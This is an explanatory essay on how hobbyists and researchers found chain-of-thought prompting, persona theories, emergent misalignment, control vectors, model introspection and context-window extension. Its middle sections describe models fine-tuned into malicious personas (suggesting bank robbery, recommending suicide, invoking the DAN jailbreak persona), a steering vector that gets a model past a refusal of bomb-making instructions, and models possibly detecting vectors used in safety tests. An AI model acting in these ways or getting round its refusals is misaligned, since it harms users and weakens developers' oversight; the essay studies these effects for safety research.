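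The players' version reached a wide audience in April 2026, when the journalist Alex Reisner published "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'" in The Atlantic. According to Lara Translate's summary, Robertson was by then a doctoral student at Stanford who remembered little about his post and had no interest in fame. Some retellings get the dates wrong. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did*, for example, dates the players' work to 2022 and Google's paper to January 2024, both two years late. Anyone who combined Nolan's date for the players with the paper's real date would conclude that the players came second.

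Reisner's claim that the AI industry is "just copying a trick" from these players goes too far. Besides the lack of evidence for copying, companies now do much more than ask models for steps. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI quoted in Willison (2025), explains that developers train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that the models learn by themselves to break problems down and recheck their work. Reisner has better grounds for doubting that the written steps record how the model reached its answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that writing the steps improves results, but that they do not necessarily reflect what goes on inside the model.

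### Did anyone keep it quiet?

Some people who worry about the speed of AI progress say that those who knew of the technique deliberately kept it from spreading. The claim surfaced in an online argument after the release of ChatGPT, in which one side said it had heard from several sources that the idea came from AI Dungeon and that people had held it back for a significant time. On this account, the secrecy delayed faster AI progress, because once the technique was public, companies began fine-tuning models to use it, and the more impressive models attracted investment that sped up later development.

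A sceptic in the same argument doubted nearly all of this, saying that AI companies had discussed step-by-step reasoning many times without any help from a game, because it is what you try when you want a model to do mathematics. The sceptic thought the idea became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect on the pace of AI.

The surviving record gives little support to the claim that the technique was kept secret. Kleptid's and Robertson's posts were public in 2020, and Gwern, who helped to publicise the technique, recalls that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely. Individuals may still have chosen to say nothing, but nobody in the argument named one or showed what they had withheld. The sceptic is probably right that any silence on the forums made little difference to companies that were already training models on written solutions.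 The claim that the technique needed better models is weaker, since GPT-3 could already benefit from it in July 2020, 18 months before the best-known paper.

If silence about step-by-step reasoning had kept the technique from spreading, people outside the companies would have been worse off. Evaluators who hadn't heard of it would have kept underestimating GPT-3.

### What OpenAI's tests had missed

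OpenAI had tested GPT-3's arithmetic before releasing it. As Nye and colleagues recount, the model struggled to add numbers of more than three digits, even after seeing solved examples. The result was accurate for those prompts, but readers could easily take it for a limit of the model. Within weeks, players were getting past similar limits by writing their prompts differently.

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt. Wei and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their experiments, writing that ordinary prompting "only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". Three of them tried to write worked examples that would teach a model to reverse a list of five items. Two failed despite their best efforts, but the third wrote a prompt with which the model solved the task perfectly. If only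 the first two had tested the model, they could have reported in good faith that it lacked the ability.

The players' discovery is relevant to safety because a developer testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon could also miss an ability that a different prompt would reveal, and that mistake would matter much more than underestimating the model's arithmetic. The players were not looking for a safety finding, and it was others who drew the lesson. Companies have mostly closed this particular gap by training models to write out their steps, but they cannot know which other techniques they have yet to think of.

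The case is weaker evidence about people who modify models, because the players changed only their prompts. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, so nobody on 4chan could fine-tune the model or examine its internal activity, and anyone who could type a prompt could use Robertson's methods. If the hidden ability had been dangerous, OpenAI could also have changed the model or cut off access. A developer cannot do this once people have downloaded the weights, and those people can search for hidden abilities by changing the weights as well as the prompts.

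## Persona effects, 2022 to 2026

AI Dungeon's players often put hard questions to a clever character instead of asking GPT-3 directly. By 2022, people who had spent long hours with such models were developing that habit into a theory that a language model plays characters, and that its current character explains much of what it does. If so, a model that plays a helpful assistant can probably play a worse character, and developers would want to know what makes it switch. The early theorists mostly prompted models and did not modify them, so they were close to the hobbyist modifiers but not really part of that group.

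### Simulators

The best-known version of the theory is "Simulators", which a pseudonymous writer called janus posted in September 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers on AI safety had sorted imagined AIs into types such as the oracle, which answers a question and waits for the next one. Janus argued that language models fit none of these types.

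Developers train such a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text by people with every sort of goal. Janus argues that a good predictor must therefore be able to continue a smuggler's plan as well as a physics lecture. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its output to the objects that move under those laws. In this comparison, the model need not share the aims of a character whose words it predicts, just as the law of gravity has no goal for where a ball lands. Janus concludes that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any skill level up to its own limit.

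Janus based the idea on hours of writing with GPT models and watching characters appear, change and vanish with the scene, but did not measure these effects. The philosopher David Chalmers had anticipated the idea when he compared GPT-3 to a chameleon soon after its release.

The argument in "Simulators" covers models trained only to predict text, and its weakest step is extending that argument to the products people use. Companies train these models further to give answers that people rate highly. The result might still be a neutral mechanism playing an assistant, or it might have acquired aims of its own. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost anything a model says could be attributed to some character. Janus was working at Conjecture, an AI safety company, at the time, so "Simulators" does not count as hobbyist work, although it grew out of the same kind of play.

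### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, from 2023, builds on janus's theory with the more specific claim that after you train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The effect is named after Waluigi, Luigi's spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's games.

Nardo's example is a prompt in which a character called Bob agrees that croissants are terrible. A reader who met this dialogue on the first page of a novel might think that Bob sincerely hates croissants, or that he secretly loves them but is afraid to say so. Nardo argues that the model's predictions mix the two. The opposite character is plausible partly because text that states a rule often appears near text about people breaking it, as when a forum bans talk of pink elephants because its members keep talking about them. Specifying a character also takes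 a lot of detail, but once that is done, reversing each trait is enough to specify the opposite character. And a story that introduces kind, dog-loving heroes will probably soon introduce a villain like Cruella de Vil.

Nardo then conjectures that the mixture tends to collapse into the bad character and stay there. A single rebellious line rules out a loyal citizen, but polite lines never rule out a secret rebel, who can pass for loyal. Nardo's evidence is a list of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned rude and never became polite again.

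Under Nardo's assumptions, a model that has turned rude stays rude, but it does not follow that every long conversation turns rude. Suppose the model is equally likely to be playing a character who is always polite or a secretly rude one who is polite in 90 per cent of replies. The rude character would give 20 polite replies in a row only about 12 per cent of the time, so after 20 polite replies, the chance that the model is playing the rude character has fallen from 50 to about 11 per cent. Half of all conversations will never turn rude, however long they last.

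The Sydney conversations are also weak evidence. People shared them because they had gone wrong, and once the text a model is continuing includes a rude reply, more rudeness is likely whether or not the theory is true. Nardo also cites experiments in which language models expressed a wish not to be shut down, but their trainers had not asked for the opposite. The croissant example involves a prompt, but the claim is about training.

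*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a version of the effect for an idealised model. It treats the output as a weighted combination of personas, each of which shifts the log-probabilities of tokens in its own direction. Suppose training adds weight δ to the good persona, whose shift has size ‖v‖, and the combined output can change by at most ε. If δ‖v‖ is larger than ε plus the size of all the unrelated changes, then a persona that shifts the output the other way must have gained weight to cancel the excess. The theorem assumes the limit ε, and it does not show that training a real model keeps the total change within so tight a limit.

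### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported the experiment that brought personas into mainstream safety research. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and also produced it in open-weight models.

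At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, and had another model grade the replies. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion.

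To study the model's internal activity, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the model's activity, so researchers can add or subtract it like a control vector. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad fine-tuning. They added each one in turn to the original GPT-4o and identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

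The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned replies, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned copies reduced them. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm or fiction. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and its written reasoning sometimes described it as a "bad boy" or as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that ChatGPT users had used to get around refusals.

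Wang and colleagues explain all this by arguing that a model learns many personas, including bad ones, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens whatever makes wrong answers more likely, including a persona who would give them. That persona has other habits too, so the model also behaves badly elsewhere. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and then how that person would behave in other situations. Training the insecure-code model on only 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to about zero.

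Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open-weight models, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned replies up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

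Anthropic's persona vectors are control vectors for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how a program can extract one from only a description of the trait. Developers can also use the vector to watch for the trait during training. Su and colleagues (2026) used persona vectors to argue that harmful fine-tuning changes a model's character and not just its performance at one task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that they measured how closely the model's activity lined up with the vectors, which shows an association but not a cause. Anthropic calls the general idea the persona selection model, in which a model learns many characters from text and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

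Some evidence doesn't fit a simple switch from one character to another. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models filled in questionnaires in various roles. Those fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme ratings, and their answers varied more when they repeated a question in the same role. In one large Qwen model, the internal differences between roles also spanned fewer dimensions after this fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore damage a model's ability to play any character well, besides strengthening the bad ones.

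### How the forum theories fared

The experiments support janus's central idea that a model trained on text learns many characters and that something other than its knowledge determines which one it plays. But finding that a villain-like feature controls some bad behaviour does not establish the claim in "Simulators" that the model as a whole has no aims of its own. Nor did janus predict that flawed code would bring out a villain, which is what surprised people.

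None of these studies seems to have tested the Waluigi effect directly. A proper test would train one copy of a model to be honest, leave another copy alone, and measure how much effort it takes to make each one lie. Wang and colleagues came closest when they repeated their experiments on "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. If training a model to be good makes its opposite easier to reach, the safety-trained models should have become misaligned more readily. Safety training made no meaningful difference with ordinary fine-tuning, and when the researchers rewarded wrong answers instead, the helpful-only models became more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. These results count against Nardo's claim, though not decisively, because a helpful-only model has still learned to play a helpful assistant.

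Nardo's point about reversing traits has held up better. With a control vector for honesty, you can make a model less honest by changing the sign of one number. But this also works for traits that nobody trained the model to have, so it does not show that training a model to be honest makes lying easier.

Wang and colleagues cite neither "Simulators" nor Nardo's post when they set out their persona explanation. They were evidently willing to cite forums, since they cite a 2020 forum post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, from which they took a way of interpreting features. The search that found the toxic persona feature did not rely on any theory of characters, so they may have reached the persona explanation from their own data. The forum writers still wrote down the general idea first.

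### Why a research team established it

Many members of r/LocalLLaMA could have produced emergent misalignment at home. Wang and colleagues recount that Turner and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, and even by training the smallest possible LoRA, with one column in B and one row in A, on a single table of weights. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining coherent 99 per cent of the time.

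Some hobbyists may have come across the effect before February 2025 and mentioned it only in a Discord chat. But even people who fine-tuned models every week might have missed it, or seen it without recognizing it.

Hobbyists generally want good training data. Someone who wants a better coding model collects code that works and has no reason to collect thousands of examples with hidden flaws. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers and found that broad misalignment appeared only once the share of incorrect answers reached somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent, so an ordinary amateur dataset with a few mistakes would probably have been safe. They also saw some misalignment after five to ten training steps on ordinary human-written text, but the model was slightly incoherent too. A hobbyist would most likely have discarded it as a failed fine-tune and tried again.

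Emergent misalignment is also easy to miss because it appears outside the task the model was trained for. People who fine-tune a model for code test it on code, and a misaligned model may still write code well enough. To see the problem, someone has to ask it an unrelated question, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and compare its answer with that of a copy trained on good code. Hobbyists who want villains for their stories would not be surprised that a model can play one.

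OpenAI itself missed something similar for a while. Wang and colleagues found that the company's helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which it used for internal tests, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. They think the training that removed its refusals probably caused this. A helpful-only model is much like an uncensored model, so people who make uncensored models might find the same fault if they looked for it. Their usual test, whether the model complies with a request, would not reveal unrequested advice.

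### Vogel's repeng

Hobbyists took up control vectors from academic research. In October 2023 Andy Zou, Long Phan and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety and other institutions on reading and changing a model's internal activity. In January 2024 the programmer Theia Vogel released repeng, a free library for changing that activity with a few lines of code. *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* introduces the library on Vogel's website, vgel.me, with examples on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model.

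To make an honesty vector, Vogel wrote pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other an untruthful person, and both were followed by the same opening words of a simple factual statement. The library takes the difference in the model's activity within each pair and uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, rather than averaging the activity for each group. This produces one vector per layer, and the process took about a minute.

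Vogel asked the model what it would tell the boss after a late party. With the honesty vector at strength −2, it replied that the sky was green and that it had spent the night on the moon. At −1.5 it told a believable lie about a work event, and at −0.3 it gave a tidied-up version of the truth. A prompt can ask for a lie, but it is hard to specify in words how dishonest the answer should be. The vector also has limits. At strength 3, the model got stuck repeating a phrase about a global pandemic.

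The post also reproduced a result from the original paper with obvious safety implications. With a modest happiness vector applied, the model cheerfully began to answer a request for bomb-making instructions that it had just refused. Vogel presented this as a known result, so credit for it belongs to Zou and colleagues. Vogel added a tool that let anyone with a graphics card check the result, and also reported some puzzles. One was that the honesty vector changed how the model described someone else's honesty. When a person asked how to avoid prison, the model's response questioned their motives without the vector but called them honest with it. The vector evidently captured something about honesty in general as well as the model's own truthfulness. Vogel asked readers for an explanation but did not test one.

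Another vector was meant to make the model more self-aware, but the model started describing itself as a system for understanding human emotions. Vogel could not separate the two effects and challenged readers to do better. Almost two years later, Vogel used repeng to study self-awareness more carefully.

### Planting a thought in Qwen

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, tested whether Claude could detect concepts injected into its activity. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", then added a vector for a concept and asked whether it detected anything. When he injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting. The two best models, Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and none of Anthropic's released models reported a thought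 in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey stressed that the ability was unreliable and that he had not shown that the models represent their own state as such.

If models can report on their internal states, developers might learn about those states by asking. The same ability could also make deception easier, and a model might detect the vectors that researchers add to it during safety tests. Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment on it.

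Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, tried it on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. Vogel was between jobs at the time and signed the paper as independent, then joined a research group soon afterwards. The experiment went like this:

1. Use repeng to make a vector for "cat", by comparing prompts that ask the model to talk about cats with prompts that ask it to talk about anything.
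2. Have the model process a message about injected thoughts and a fixed, empty reply, while adding the vector to its middle layers.
3. Remove the vector, but keep the cache, a store of numbers computed for the earlier tokens that the model draws on when it processes later ones.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought, begin its reply with "The answer is", and read off the probability that the next word is "yes".

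The vector is gone by step 4, so it cannot directly push the answer towards "yes". The model also writes nothing while the vector is active, so its answer cannot be based on odd text it produced earlier. Any trace of the cat therefore has to come through the cache.

At first, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.15 to 0.52 per cent, so the model would still almost always have answered "no". Vogel then added to the prompt the summary of Lindsey's paper and an explanation, based on a post by janus, of how a model could access its earlier states. With these additions, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 53 per cent with one. With a "bread" vector, it reached 20 per cent.

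The version on vgel.me describes several controls. When Vogel asked questions whose answer was obviously "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.001 to 0.005 per cent. Replacing the helpful passage with meaningless Latin filler of the same length cut the "yes" probability from 53 to 4 per cent. In another control, which began as a programming mistake, the prompt told the model the wrong place to look for the injection, and the probability fell to 22 per cent.

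How convincing these controls are depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The shift of 0.004 percentage points is a fivefold increase from a very low starting point, while the original cat result without the helpful passage was an increase of about three and a half times. Measured as a ratio, the first result is no stronger than the control. The injection had a much larger effect with the helpful passage, multiplying the odds of "yes" by about 150, but with the Latin filler it multiplied them by about 220, from a much lower start. Vogel's conclusion that the content of the passage caused the improvement therefore holds in percentage points but not in odds. The result for the wrong location holds up on both measures, with an increase of only about eight times.

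Vogel also ran the experiment on emergent misalignment, because Betley and colleagues had published a misaligned version of the same model. Vogel let the misaligned version process the first messages, then gave its cache to the original. With the helpful passage, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8 to 6 per cent. When Vogel asked the misaligned version what it was thinking about, it said dinner. Vogel took this to fit another forum writer's account, in which harmful fine-tuning mostly strips away the assistant persona and leaves something closer to the ordinary people in the training text. One reply cannot decide between this account and the one in which fine-tuning produces a villain, but the observation is worth following up because laboratories have focused on villains.

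### Introspection or confusion?

Victor Godet had already raised a serious objection to experiments of this kind. Godet is a physicist at CNRS, France's national research organisation, and was new to the study of models' internal activity. In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet ran a simplified version of Lindsey's test on models of up to 22 billion weights. The injected vector made them answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought, but a strong enough vector also made them answer "yes" when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3.

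Godet's explanation was that when a model starts out almost certain of "no", any large disturbance makes it less certain, which raises the probability of "yes" whatever the question. As the vector got stronger, the curves for the two questions rose in much the same way. At some strengths the model said "yes" to the question about thoughts and "no" to the sum, which a less careful experimenter could have mistaken for introspection.

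Godet raised this objection in a comment on Vogel's post and suggested asking the model for a specific fact about the injection, such as whether it was at the beginning or the end of the prompt. Vogel replied that Godet's vectors were still active while the model answered, whereas the Qwen vectors were not. Vogel had also found that answers to the control questions did not go wrong at the strength used in the experiment, though they did at about 25 times that strength. Godet was persuaded that something like introspection might be happening, and ran the suggested test.

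In *Introspection via localization*, Godet showed models five short sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Models with around a billion weights did better than that, larger ones did better again, and one with 27 billion weights scored 98 per cent over 50 predictions when the injection was at the best layer. General confusion could not produce this result, because a confused model would name the wrong sentence. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, the answers fell to chance.

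A reader then ran another control on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The model identified the injected sentence at least as well when asked which sentence was the most abstract as when asked where the thought was. Godet took this to confirm that the model perceives the injection as something that stands out. It could equally mean that the injection makes one sentence seem different, and that the model reports the difference without detecting that anyone has altered its activity. The exchange took place in public between people who had published their code, and each round produced a better experiment.

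Vogel's new research group turned the study into a full paper, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). They used nine concepts instead of two, made each vector ten times from different random starts, and tried 24 versions of the prompt. With the helpful passage, the average probability of "yes" was 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect.

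They also followed up on Godet's complaint by testing a wider range of control questions. Responses to questions with obvious answers hardly changed. But responses to questions that commonly confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under some prompts they shifted more than responses to the question about injected thoughts. Confusion therefore remains part of the explanation.

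The researchers got better evidence by asking the model which concept they had injected. They gave it a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer, before the final output. Under the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but it never identified "cats" or "bread", the two concepts Vogel had started with. The model's choices carried 1.66 bits of information, compared with about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts.

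Detection depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt, so testing only one prompt on one model could have been misleading. Telling the model, wrongly, that someone had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The highest detection score, 84 per cent, came from a page of Latin filler followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. The passage that had helped Qwen reduced detection accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent in a 70-billion-weight Llama model.

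After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent in the later layers of the Qwen model, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. An evaluator who reads only the finished answers would miss this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore warn developers not to assume that a model cannot detect vectors added during a safety test. They also warn that other abilities might be hidden in the same way.

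vgel and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, point to other groups that were working on open models at the same time. Lederman and Mahowald found that models could often tell that something had been injected but not what it was, and tended to guess common words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues found that models which pass the detection test cannot reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a matching change to the text they are given, which suggests that they detect anything unusual. *Introspection or entropy?* goes further and argues that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection at all. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They claim only that the model can report on an intervention, and have not tested whether it could pass Singh's comparison.

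The best explanation so far comes from Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey. In an open model from Google, they traced detection to early features that switch off later ones, which otherwise produce a default answer of "no". Removing the model's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The model lacked the ability before its assistant training and had it afterwards. These results support part of Vogel's suspicion that training teaches models to deny having such an ability, although the same training seems to have created it.

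## Longer context windows, 2023

In June 2023 a hobbyist and a team at Meta independently published the same way to make Llama handle much longer texts. The discovery is about capabilities rather than safety, but it is a useful comparison because the people involved named each other in their posts and papers, while Google's papers on step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the AI Dungeon players.

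### Why long texts broke the model

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. For the first Llama models this was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) report in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* that a model given a longer text could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was only 100 tokens earlier, at position 2,900. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from about 7 to more than 1,000, as bad as for an untrained model.

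The trouble comes from how Llama keeps track of word order. In each layer, the model gives every token two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more the first token draws on the second. In the smallest Llama model, each list has 128 numbers. A method called rotary position embedding (RoPE) groups them into 64 pairs and turns each pair like the hand of a clock. For a token at position m, pair j turns by m × 10,000^(−2j/128) radians, where j runs from 0 to 63. The match between two tokens then depends on what they contain and how far apart they are.

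The fastest hand completes a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest would need about 54,000. Over 2,048 tokens the slowest hand moves only about 14 degrees, but by position 6,000 it has moved 40, which is further than the model was trained on for that hand.

Fine-tuning the model on longer texts extended its context window very slowly. After more than 10,000 training batches, Chen and colleagues had increased the usable window from 2,048 tokens to only 2,560.

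### Squeezing the positions

In a blog post about training SuperHOT, a set of LoRA weights for Llama, the hobbyist kaiokendev described a way to extend the context window with less training. The method scales down the positions in a long text to fit the range the model was trained on. If L is the old window and L′ the new one, each position m becomes m × L/L′. Extending the window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens means dividing every position by four, so position 6,000 becomes 1,500 and position 6,001 becomes 1,500.25. Fractional positions work because the model encodes positions as angles, which can take any value. The model needs a little fine-tuning to adapt to the closer spacing.

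Members of r/LocalLLaMA and users of llama.cpp took up the idea, and another hobbyist soon offered more than a dozen popular models with SuperHOT's longer context window.

Chen and colleagues, all at Meta, had developed the same method and called it Position Interpolation. They heard about kaiokendev's post just before they released their paper, and added a paragraph that described it as concurrent work. By then they had trained models with up to 65 billion weights, so they almost certainly did not take the idea from the post. Kaiokendev published the method first, but it would have come out that month anyway.

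Meta's paper added controlled tests and a tentative explanation. The team extended the smallest model to 8,192 tokens with 1,000 steps of training on 32 data-centre graphics cards. The extended model's perplexity on books was 6.95 at 8,192 tokens, compared with 7.20 for the original model at 2,048. A copy trained on long texts for ten times as many steps, but without the squeezing, scored 7.69. The team also extended models to 32,768 tokens, with a small loss of quality on short texts.

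Chen and colleagues explained the result by treating the match between two tokens as a sum of waves that varies with the distance between them. Training keeps this sum reasonable at distances up to 2,048, but nothing controls it beyond that. When they fitted such a sum to random points within the trained range, it stayed roughly between −1 and 1 there but passed 8,000 outside. Squeezing the positions means the model only needs values between whole-number distances it was trained on, and smooth waves cannot change much over so small a gap.

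They proved that, between two neighbouring distances, the sum departs from a straight line by at most dh/(32 ln 10,000), or about dh/295. Here d is the length of a query and h is the size of the largest product of query and key numbers. The older bound for distances outside the range is at least 2dh, about 600 times as large. These are upper bounds on slightly different quantities, so the proof doesn't show that squeezing makes errors 600 times smaller.

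### Uneven scaling

Before the end of June, the Reddit user bloc97 had read both accounts and posted an improvement, *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. Dividing every position by four also pushes neighbouring tokens closer together, so the fastest rotation in the model's position encoding turns 14 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57. Bloc97 argued that this makes it hard for the model to tell the order of nearby words, drawing on neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory. This mathematical account of how networks learn suggests that they struggle with fine detail when their inputs vary too slowly.

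Bloc97's solution was to slow the slower hands more and leave the fastest unchanged, which requires changing only the base in the RoPE formula, normally 10,000. If b is the old base and s is the factor by which the window should grow, the new base is b × s^(128/126). With s = 4, the base becomes about 40,900. The slowest hand then turns at exactly a quarter of its old speed, as it would under Position Interpolation. A hand in the middle turns at about half its old speed, and the fastest keeps its old speed.

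The test used the smallest Llama model and 40 prompts of more than 12,000 tokens each. Without fine-tuning, uneven scaling gave much lower perplexity than SuperHOT's method for the same increase in window size, though bloc97 had to set the factor to 8 to get the increase that SuperHOT got with 4. The change took three lines of code, and bloc97 shared a notebook for others to run. Bloc97 had worked out the formula "during lunch" and had neither the time nor the hardware to try fine-tuning.

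Some of the reasoning in the post was wrong. Bloc97 cited Meta's figure of 600 as a limit on how far positions could be squeezed, but it is a ratio between two mathematical bounds. The post also predicted that fine-tuning would improve the method further. According to EleutherAI, the volunteer research group, uneven scaling beat Position Interpolation only in models without fine-tuning, and did worse than it after fine-tuning on long texts. Changing the base had pushed some of the rotations that encode position slightly past the angles the model had seen in training.

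Bloc97 fixed this in a proposed code change on GitHub. The new version, NTK-by-parts, sorts the hands by how many turns they complete within the original window. For Llama, a hand that completes more than 32 turns keeps its speed, since it can only help the model measure short distances. A hand that never completes a turn slows by the full factor s, and those in between slow by a smaller factor.

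A fixed factor makes the model slightly worse on short texts, and the model still breaks down once the text outgrows the new window. Another user, emozilla, proposed recalculating the factor s as the text grows, by dividing the current length by the original window and never letting s fall below 1. A 1,000-token text is then unaffected, and s reaches 2 only at 4,096 tokens. *LLM Context Length Extension* quotes emozilla's post, which begins by crediting kaiokendev.

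### From Reddit to a conference

The two Reddit users then wrote up their work in a research paper, *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023). It lists contact addresses for Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle that begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", at Nous Research, a group that releases open models. Their co-authors were Honglu Fan, of EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and Enrico Shippole. The team presented the paper at ICLR 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

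YaRN adds one step to NTK-by-parts, which multiplies the score for each match between a query and a key by (0.1 ln s + 1)², where s is how many times longer the new window is. When s is 16, the multiplier is about 1.6. This shifts more of the model's attention to the tokens that match best. Peng and colleagues found the formula by fitting a curve to experiments on four sizes of Llama rather than deriving it. They also found that Meta's theoretical bound could not predict how well the different methods would work.

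The main gain was a reduction in computing time. *YaRN: Efficient Context Window Extension of Large Language Models* reports extending the smallest Llama model's context window to 32,000 tokens with 128 hours of computing on one type of data-centre GPU. It puts the time Meta needed to reach 16,000 tokens with Position Interpolation at 640 hours. It also reports that the perplexity of a Llama 2 model trained on texts of 64,000 tokens kept improving up to 128,000 tokens.

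Extending the context window this far still made the model somewhat worse. On multiple-choice exam questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, the original small Llama scored 35.7. After a sixteenfold extension and 400 training steps, it scored 25.9 with Position Interpolation, 30.0 with YaRN and 32.7 with NTK-by-parts. Position Interpolation's poor result may be partly due to the short training, since Meta had used more steps with that method.

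### Did Meta adopt the hobbyists' method?

Peng and colleagues report that Meta was already using the Reddit methods in its programming model Code Llama, and that Alibaba was using emozilla's version in Qwen 7B. However, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, present Meta's method as a variation on Position Interpolation. They raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and fine-tuned the model on sequences of 16,384 tokens. The model then handled inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. A footnote in the revised version of the paper adds that "bloc97" had proposed increasing the base "concurrently to our work".

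Code Llama came out about two months after bloc97's post, so Meta's team had time to borrow the idea, but they could also have reached it independently. They chose a round number instead of using bloc97's formula and, unlike bloc97, wanted to make the model less biased towards nearby tokens. The evidence doesn't show whether they borrowed it, but both sides agree on what bloc97 proposed and where.

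Later papers continued to cite these posts. *PoSE* (2023) credits the original squeezing method to both kaiokendev and Meta. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, cite both Reddit posts but give the author of each as "LocalLLaMA", the name of the forum. *An Evaluation of Context Length Extrapolation in Long Code via Positional Embeddings* (2026) still lists emozilla's post by its title.

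### How well the extensions worked

A model can have low perplexity on a long text without being able to use all of it, because nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. An and colleagues hid a number in long passages of meaningless text and asked a Llama 2 model to find it. With bloc97's scaling and no fine-tuning, the model usually found the number when it was near the beginning, but only 40 to 80 per cent of the time when it was in the middle. Emozilla's version lowered a small Llama 2 chat model's score on one set of questions about long course material from 29 to 14.

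*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), from a Princeton group, reports that methods with minimal training, including Position Interpolation and YaRN, fail even a simple test of finding one planted fact in a long text. Peng and colleagues had reported good results on a similar test with a hidden five-digit number, so success evidently depended on the details of the test. Developers have since extended context windows much further by training directly on long texts, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now explains how to fine-tune a model on a single sequence of about a million tokens.

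### Why the credit survived

The hobbyists had a working method as early as anyone and improved it within days. Meta had the hardware to test it on large models and the mathematicians to analyse it. Both groups had reason to read each other's work because almost everybody wanted longer context windows. Role-players wanted characters who remembered the start of a story, and companies wanted models that could read whole reports.

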